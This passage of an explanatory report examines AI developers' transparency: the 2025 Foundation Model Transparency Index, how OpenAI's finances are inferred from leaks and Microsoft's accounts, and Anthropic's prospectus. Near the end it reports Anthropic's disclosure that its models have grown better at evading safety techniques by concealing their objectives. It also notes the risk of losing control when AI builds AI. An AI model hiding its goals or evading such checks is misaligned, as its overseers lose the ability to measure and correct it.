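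The table leaves out the point for publishing a roadmap because the scores by topic don't show which of these five companies earned it. Nine of the 13 companies did, and it could add at most one to any total. Wan and colleagues link the popularity of roadmaps to some companies' wish to plan a path to human-level AI and others' need to attract investment.

Together the five developers earned 13 of the 70 points in the table, or 19 percent, compared with their average of 33 percent across the whole index. Five of the 13 points were for permitted uses, which every company in the index earned by publishing an acceptable use policy. Without that indicator, the five developers earned 8 of 65 points.

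An acceptable use policy also reveals little about commercial plans. A policy that allows customers to use a model for legal research doesn't show whether the developer is building a product to replace junior lawyers. Another indicator, which comes closer to intended use, requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. Seven of the 13 companies provided a list. OpenAI pointed the scorers to its launch announcement for the o3 model, which praised its coding, math, science and visual perception. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI no point because the announcement described what the model was good at without identifying what OpenAI had set out to improve.

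How a developer allocates its computing power may be the most informative of the missing facts. OpenAI's answer on this was again "Not disclosed". In the sample answer, 60 percent goes to the first stage of training and 15 percent to safety. If a real developer published similar figures each year, readers could see whether its priorities were changing.

### Why companies withhold the information

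Anthropic said it withheld information for 27 of the 100 indicators because the information was proprietary and keeping it private protected the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

Google was more specific than Anthropic about its reasons. It said that publishing the total cost of a model could compromise highly confidential business information, and that some effects of its models were hard to measure. It also argued that rivals could combine an exact figure for computing power with other facts about the model to work out how Google had built it.

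Google's argument is reasonable for exact technical figures, especially if a company must publish many of them together. It is weaker for costs, since a developer can earn that point with a figure rounded to one significant digit. An answer of $200 million could mean anything from $150 million to $250 million. The argument hardly applies to the share of usage that comes from businesses, which reveals nothing about how to build a model, though it might help a rival decide which customers to pursue.

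### Did transparency really fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding.

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 test, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of older ones, and nine were unchanged. Many of the changes were meant to make points harder to earn. Under the old rules, for example, a company could get credit for describing a language model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation".

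The companies in the index also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time, and none scored above 32. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, even though the test was harder. Individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped answering essentially the same question. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page,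 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, but the number that agreed still fell from 14 to seven.

Only one of the seven impact indicators, which covers the developer's own products, carried over from the earlier editions, so these results don't show whether developers have become more secretive about their commercial plans.

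The scores are also getting old. They are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic has since published a prospectus that disclosed far more about its business than the index covered.

### What a point is worth

A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. The researchers generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the restriction. They also award it if the company lacks the information and names the party that holds it. These rules are fair to the companies, which can't publish what they don't know or have promised to keep secret. But a developer could presumably earn the point for government use by stating that all its government contracts are confidential, without revealing what the government had bought.

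The rules may have especially helped the business-focused companies. Writer earned all five points for usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of usage. They also report that IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack key information about how their customers use the models. The high usage scores therefore seem to partly reflect the companies' candor about what they don't know.

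Scores also depend on whether an answer meets the criteria, not on whether it is true. The $10 million figure, for example, is IBM's own estimate. All points count equally, so a company earns as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for naming its five largest government contracts.

Wan and colleagues disclose several ties to the industry. Percy Liang, one of the index's authors, co-founded the AI company Together AI, and Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025 and no longer worked on the project after that. Neither fact gives a specific reason to doubt the scores, which anyone can check against the published reports. Rishi Bommasani's role is more relevant to weighing the evidence. He helps lead the index and was also the first author of the California report that argued for more disclosure, so the two works are not independent.

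The 100 indicators do not cover revenue, profit, or the developer's forecast of how its models will affect jobs, and this is their most important limit for judging commercial transparency. A private developer could score 100 without revealing whether it was making money or how many jobs it expected its customers to cut. The closest indicator on social effects is the benefits assessment, which does not require any account of negative effects. Earlier editions covered which sectors of the economy a model affected, but the 2025 edition replaced this with questions about products and users.

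## How are the finances of private AI companies known?

Private developers don't have to publish their accounts, but outsiders know quite a lot about the finances of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and was still private in early December 2026. OpenAI announces a few figures, and others come from leaks by people who have seen what it tells investors. Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier and part-owner, has to report its side of the relationship in its own accounts. Each source gives a partial picture, and the best-known figure, annualized revenue, is the easiest to misread.

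### What OpenAI announces

OpenAI tends to announce growth rates, or totals for one part of the business. In August 2026 it said its advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In December it said that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, as reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). A growth rate without a starting figure doesn't show how big the business is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more helpful figure in November, when he said that businesses now provide more than half of revenue.

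Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. It is an informal measure, and Forlini notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. The choice matters a great deal for a fast-growing company. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, earns $0.9 billion in July, $1.0 billion in August and $1.4 billion in September:

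| Period used | Revenue in the period | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quarter | $3.3 billion | $13.2 billion |
| September | $1.4 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Best day in September | $60 million | $21.9 billion |

Larkfield could quote any of the three figures without making up any sales. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, which would make part of its run rate a forecast.

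OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, an annual rate of $40 billion. Its reported run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion. Both figures can be right, because revenue was growing and the run rate reflects a later period. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the November pace, at $12.5 billion, OpenAI's revenue for all of 2026 will be about $35 billion. That total includes a reported $6.7 billion in the second quarter, up 18 percent from the first, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first quarter.

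A run rate can be close to actual revenue. Press reports put Anthropic's at about $65 billion in July 2026, or $16 billion a quarter, and the company later filed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The measure is most misleading when growth stops, because readers can no longer treat it as a low estimate of next year's revenue. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini relays, OpenAI's run rate in November had barely changed in two months and was about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

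### A $20 billion correction

Companies also differ in what they count as revenue. AI developers sell some of their services through cloud providers, which rent out computing power and offer the developers' models alongside it. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service this way and the cloud provider keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 in sales and a $20 expense, while one that reports net revenue records $80 in sales. If running the service costs another $60, both make a $20 profit, but the first appears to be a quarter larger, with a profit margin of 20 percent instead of 25.

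Anthropic records the full price of partner sales, while OpenAI records only its share of some of them. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the developer's role in the sale. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the difference depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

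This difference caused a large error in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, and other outlets carried similar figures. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported from investor documents that it was closer to $50 billion. A Reuters story, carried by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, confirmed the lower figure through an anonymous source. Axios then learned that the extra $20 billion came from counting partner sales in full, because investors had wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

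AI stocks fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Landymore writes that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders claimed. That reading seems wrong, since OpenAI hadn't lost any customers or sales between the two reports. But investors still had reason to be annoyed, because they had been pricing other companies' shares partly on a number whose definition nobody had published.

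The corrected figures are consistent. Mills had also reported that the run rate had risen more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter, so the gross run rate began the quarter at about $41 billion. If the ratio of net to gross was the same then as in September, the net run rate began at about $29 billion. A steady rise from $29 billion to $50 billion averages about $40 billion a year, and three months at that rate comes to about $10 billion, the amount OpenAI later told investors it had earned.

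Even if OpenAI made all of its $70 billion in gross sales through partners, those partners would have to keep 29 cents of every dollar to account for the $20 billion correction. OpenAI sells a great deal directly, so the partners' share of the sales it reports net must be considerably larger.

Comparisons between the two companies need the same adjustment. OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter is $7 billion less than Anthropic's $17 billion. Scaling OpenAI's figure up by the September ratio gives about $14 billion, which reduces the gap to about $3 billion.

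### What leaks from investors

OpenAI's quarterly results become public because it shares them with investors, and some of the people who receive them talk to reporters. It held a call about its third quarter on November 10, 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the revenue figure, citing a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg then obtained the figure from an anonymous source, and The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's story as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). According to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter.

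The newspaper reports of these figures all trace back to what OpenAI told its investors, so they don't independently confirm each other. They show that OpenAI gave investors the figures, but not that the figures are right.

OpenAI's reported operating loss is also an "adjusted" figure. An operating loss is the amount by which a business's running costs exceed its revenue, and companies often adjust it by leaving out costs they consider unrepresentative. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s reporting, explains that OpenAI's figure left out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including it raises the loss to $13.5 billion. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue by its own measure and $1.35 with share-based pay included. Share-based pay uses no cash, but it is a cost to existing shareholders because it shrinks their stakes.

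Neither figure shows how fast OpenAI is using up its money. Outsiders rely on another leak for that, a forecast reported by The Information that the company will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate. But the phrase could also cover assets that OpenAI can't spend, and an anonymous remark doesn't include the accounting notes that would show whether it does.

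People who leak financial figures choose which ones to leak. When Mills reported the $70 billion run rate in September, Axios couldn't learn anything about OpenAI's expenses. The company was raising money that autumn, and people who own or hope to sell its shares benefit from reports of fast growth. The later leaks about losses and missed targets show that unflattering figures also get out, though perhaps more slowly.

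### What Microsoft's accounts show

A listed company's filings are stronger evidence than a leak, because the company can face penalties under securities law for misstating its results. Microsoft's accounts are useful for learning about OpenAI's finances because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power.

US accounting rules generally require a company with a large minority stake in another to record its share of the other's profit or loss. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.086 billion in the three months to September 2025. Dividing that amount by Microsoft's ownership share gives an estimate of OpenAI's total loss for the quarter.

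Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and that its stake would have been 32.5 percent without the latest funding rounds. It isn't obvious which figure suits the quarter, so the estimate is a range:

- At 27 percent, OpenAI's loss was $3.086 billion ÷ 0.27, or about $11.4 billion.
- At 32.5 percent, it was $3.086 billion ÷ 0.325, or about $9.5 billion.

If Microsoft's figure allows for tax savings on the loss, OpenAI's loss before tax was even larger. Bloomberg's source said OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the following year to $10 billion, so revenue in that quarter was probably about $3.5 billion. By this estimate, OpenAI lost about three dollars for every dollar of revenue.

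A year later the same method failed. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI added $207 million to its net income in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing that by 27 percent would suggest that OpenAI made a profit of almost $770 million, but leaked documents showed an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. Two accounting rules could explain the difference. An investor can record a gain when the company it has invested in sells new shares at a high price, and that gain may offset the investor's share of the losses. An investor that has already written its stake down to zero also usually stops recording further losses.

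Microsoft's sales to OpenAI are easier to interpret. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of the total. OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter was also about $10 billion, so it owed Microsoft roughly as much as it took in from all its customers. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion. Microsoft's bill would be almost half of that if OpenAI counted all of it as a cost in the same quarter.

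Microsoft also reports how much OpenAI owes it. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German summary of the results, lists unpaid bills of $6 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, an increase of $1.2 billion. If nothing else changed, OpenAI paid about $8.8 billion in cash during the quarter. A creditor would watch the rising debt, though it isn't alarming when purchases are growing this fast.

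Filings like these depend on the partner being publicly listed and the relationship being large. Microsoft has reason to report a customer that provides a tenth of its revenue, but a smaller customer might never be named.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is also the best-documented example of a circular deal. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and Microsoft reports the purchases as revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its contractual share of OpenAI's revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings suggesting that OpenAI provides around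 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue.

Microsoft's adjusted results make its circular relationship with OpenAI harder to see, because they leave out the effect of its investment in the company but keep the income from sales to it. In the third quarter of 2025, this raised net income from $27.7 billion to $30.8 billion. Microsoft publishes both versions side by side, and in 2026 the adjustment slightly lowered its profit, so this is hardly concealment. But a shareholder who reads only the adjusted figure can miss the cost of owning part of OpenAI.

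Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is more than Microsoft's own money coming back, because OpenAI also has paying customers and raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026. Still, like the chipmaker that invested in Larkfield, Microsoft would lose both sales and the value of its stake if OpenAI failed.

Chipmakers have struck similar deals. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to buy a stake in OpenAI, investing up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The next month its rival AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. An "up to" figure in an announcement is a maximum, and the actual amount may be much lower.

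Many of the terms that matter most for judging these deals remain private. According to Prior, Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit margin on sales to OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether it charges a normal price or a favorable one. The $10 billion quarterly total combines payments for computing, which depend on how much computing OpenAI uses, with the revenue share, which depends on how much OpenAI sells.

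OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, dasTECHNO reports. At $10 billion a quarter, meeting that commitment would take more than six years, even if every dollar went toward it. The total doesn't show how much OpenAI must pay each year or what Microsoft could do if OpenAI couldn't pay. Microsoft's shareholders would need to know both to estimate how much they stand to lose.

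### OpenAI's draft prospectus

A public prospectus would answer many of these questions. On June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its own, OpenAI said it had submitted a confidential draft Form S-1 to the SEC. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus in late September, weeks before Anthropic filed it publicly.

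OpenAI said it hadn't decided when to go public and that "it may be a while", because some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. It didn't say in the statement what those things were. It called the decision a complicated set of trade-offs and said the filing gave it the option of going public sooner.

Employees who want to sell their shares often put pressure on a private company to go public. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to relieve some of this pressure by arranging for employees to sell shares at its valuation of about $852 billion. A private company that can let employees sell shares and still raise billions from investors has less need to list on the stock market.

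*The Straits Times* reported that by November OpenAI had put off any listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had completed the first $11 billion of that round. In early December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering both its target and its valuation. Forlini says OpenAI still plans to go public in 2027. It could list sooner if investors become harder to find, though weak growth is also a reason to wait.

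SEC staff have therefore had the draft for six months, while the public has seen none of it. OpenAI does not have to publish it until 15 days before its road show, and may never have to if it abandons the listing before then.

### What the totals leave out

Even accurate totals for revenue and losses can't show whether OpenAI's products make money. A company can lose $10.9 billion in a quarter because it spends heavily on developing its next models, or because it sells its current ones for less than they cost to run. Two invented breakdowns fit OpenAI's reported third quarter equally well:

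| | Research-heavy version | Below-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Cost of running the products | $5.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Research and other costs | $15.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | $10.9 billion |

In the first version, OpenAI could shrink its losses by selling more, or end them by cutting research. In the second, each additional sale on the same terms makes the loss bigger. The difference matters to investors and to customers, who might face a sharp price rise. Bloomberg attributes part of OpenAI's recent growth to aggressive price cuts, which makes it more pressing to know which version is true. To find out, outsiders would need to know the margin on each product, such as subscriptions, advertising and sales to software developers, and how OpenAI divides the cost of shared computers among them.

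Long-range forecasts are even harder to judge. The *Financial Times* reported internal projections that OpenAI will use up about $278 billion in cash from 2026 through 2030, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). If $45 billion of that is used in 2026, the other four years average about $58 billion each. Such a forecast depends on assumptions about prices, computing costs and how many people will pay, and readers who don't know those assumptions can't tell which bad news should change the total.

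OpenAI's advertising projection shows how much can depend on the missing assumptions. Wheatley reported in June that ads were projected to become the company's biggest source of revenue by the end of the decade. In August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in September. To reach the projection, OpenAI could show each user many more ads, attract many more users or charge advertisers much more. Showing more ads would change the product for every user, but readers can't tell from the projected total which of these OpenAI has in mind.

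## What did AI companies reveal when they offered shares to the public?

Outsiders can read about Anthropic's finances in its own filings, but they still have to piece together OpenAI's from leaks and Microsoft's accounts. The Form S-1 that Anthropic published on October 26, 2026 gave its results through June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, added the third quarter. These documents cover revenue and spending in far more detail than anything Anthropic had published voluntarily, but they are much vaguer about how the company expects its products to affect people who are neither its customers nor its investors.

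### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the next year and $4.6 billion the year after, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It then earned more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
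| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The second and third rows come from subtracting the other quarters from the annual and half-year totals.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth was much slower in the third quarter of 2026, falling back to about the rate of late 2025. The first half of 2026 therefore looks like the exception. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

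Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company as blaming the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

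The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5 billion is harder to interpret. Anthropic presumably needed most of that computing power anyway, so it could have avoided only the extra cost of buying it late. The company would have broken even if the short-term capacity had been 11 percent cheaper.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges. By that measure, it kept 15 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $2.5 billion, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

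Readers could also check some leaked figures against the amendment. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That was within 1 percent of the amount Anthropic later filed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put the adjusted margin at 11 percent, four points too low. This is only one case, but it suggests that leaks about OpenAI's losses deserve more caution than leaks about its revenue.

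Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October filing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare the results to S-1 standards, and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. Rijo notes that the third-quarter accounts are still unaudited.

### Why the net loss was so much larger

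Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, after $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Its operating losses over those nine months were less than $1.3 billion. Most of the difference is an accounting charge for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, borrows $1 billion this way, and the lenders can take shares at a price agreed at the start. If Larkfield's value then triples, the lenders can claim shares worth about $3 billion. If Larkfield carries the notes at their current value, it has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone, and the loss grows as the company becomes more valuable.

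In the first half of 2026, this kind of revaluation accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. Dina attributes another $8.8 billion to agreements with Google and Amazon to buy notes. The charges reflect a real cost to existing shareholders, who own less of the company when lenders take shares, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about whether selling Claude is profitable.

Cash is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half, although Franzen notes that the company attributed this partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

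### Customers and margins

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or 80 percent, came from businesses that pay based on how much they use Claude.

In the year to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue, up from about 950 a year earlier, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million each. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. They averaged $1.7 billion each, so losing even one would noticeably reduce revenue.

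Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms. The estimate is more informative than a published list of forbidden uses because it shows that the company has money at stake when it enforces its rules. It doesn't show how much harm those customers did, because it combines breaches of the usage policy with breaches of other contract terms.

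Press accounts of the filing disagree about the cost of computing power in the first half of 2026:

- Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary, puts it at 48 percent of revenue, which is about $7.8 billion. In 2025 it was 160 percent.
- Franzen gives $8.95 billion.
- Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development, or $12.1 billion in all.

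Kahn also relays Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Only Huxiu's figure fits that statement, so the other two probably include different costs. But even the highest of the three is less than the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned, so on average the company charged at least as much for Claude as it spent on the computing power to run it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the same is true of OpenAI.

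### $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank in its October filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, called this total the figure many investors would look for first. Reporters and analysts had to add up the contracts themselves, and their totals ranged from about $530 billion to $800 billion. The amendment put the total at approximately $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. That figure includes deals signed after the end of September. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

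At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take more than 13 years to earn the $895 billion it has committed to pay. How worrying this is depends on when the payments are due. Rijo writes that the commitments run over the next two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would come to about $45 billion a year, well below the $68 billion a year Anthropic earns at its current pace. Over ten years, they would come to almost $90 billion a year, and Anthropic would need to keep growing just to pay its suppliers.

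Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. Their contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion in future revenue as of June, according to Kahn, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised suppliers even if it doesn't use the capacity. One equipment lease commits it to $125.2 billion in rent over five years, Franzen reports, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements too.

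The company is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, the technology analyst Azhar (2026) concludes that Anthropic has become a real business with satisfied customers, but that its filing doesn't show whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Critics said private commitments like these could endanger the wider economy. Suppliers' shareholders and lenders have only been able to see how large the commitments are since October.

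### A business plan that depends on faster AI research

In the near term, Anthropic plans to sell more use of Claude to businesses and to run more of it on cheaper long-term infrastructure. Its longer-term goal is millions of autonomous agents, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center."

Mowshowitz thinks the core of the plan is instead "closing the loop", which would mean having AI agents build and train new models themselves. In his reading, Anthropic is betting on this and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The phrase also appears in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how AI has changed its own work. In 2023 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company acknowledges there that closing the loop might increase the risk of people losing control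 over AI systems.

Mowshowitz's reading fits Azhar's finding that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers abandon older models so quickly that Anthropic has to keep releasing better ones. This creates part of the commercial pressure to automate research, since AI that speeds up research would help the company release better models.

On November 2, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. On November 10 it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The public learned this from a risk warning written for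 prospective investors. Anthropic might eventually have announced it elsewhere, but its duty to keep the prospectus accurate gave it a reason to do so before the sale.

### How harm to the public becomes a cost to the company

The risk factors take up about 69,800 of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's filing. They include ordinary warnings about competition and staff, along with some very unusual ones. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's description of them as events that could harm its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations." This part of a prospectus covers a catastrophe only if it could harm the company in these ways.

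Insurance is the clearest example. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk factor is about the danger to investors that the company might have to pay enormous claims itself, but the lack of coverage also means that victims might never receive compensation.

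Anthropic similarly presented its dispute with the Pentagon as a business risk. The company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whether a government should use AI for these purposes concerns every citizen. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic warned in the risk factors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases.

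The company also listed its openness as a risk, because opponents might use its public statements about the dangers of AI against it in court. A company that fears this has a reason to tell the public less about those dangers.

### Are the costs to outsiders missing?

Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers what AI could cost shareholders but not how the company's products could harm everyone else. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) writes that the prospectus treats job displacement, rogue agents and concentrated power as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to the public.

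Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. His examples of people already harmed by AI's failures include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content.

These examples don't show that Anthropic left out anything about its own products. Amnesty International reported on the Dutch case in 2021, before Anthropic had any products on sale, and the Kenyan worker's case comes from an article about OpenAI. A register of everything that has gone wrong with AI will always include entries that one company's prospectus doesn't.

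His point about skills is stronger. He found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability that can follow when people hand their work to machines. Anthropic sells a product meant to take over skilled work, and it acknowledges in the filing that human oversight can fail when companies push for productivity. If customers' staff gradually lose the ability to check what Claude does, its mistakes will do more harm to those customers and to anyone their work affects.

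Chakravorti also argues that shareholders may eventually have to pay for harm to outsiders. Where he is right, the materiality test already covers that harm, but it leaves out harm that the company never pays for, such as a junior accountant's failure to find a first job.

### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing played down the danger "quite a lot," which is nearly the opposite of the complaint from people who found the risk factors alarming. He thinks the company did this because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complains that the filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice.

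The wording supports him on this. In the sentence ABC News quotes, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Anthropic did not say in that sentence who at the company raised the concerns or how likely those people think a disaster is.

People at Anthropic had been much more specific elsewhere. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, Nolan reports. The State of AI, a small news site, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as putting it above 10 percent within the decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. These are personal estimates, and a company doesn't have to adopt its employees'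 opinions. But an investor would probably want to know that the chief executive considers the risk this high.

Anthropic was quite blunt about other dangers in the filing. It said that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that people have already got around its safeguards. It also said that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. It warned that it increasingly relies on these models for its safety research.

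Mowshowitz's criticism therefore seems right about extinction but too sweeping about the rest. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to give up money for safety. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but will adopt the other measures in "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. If he is right, investors have fair notice that Anthropic does not plan to hold back alone.

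### What a prospectus is for

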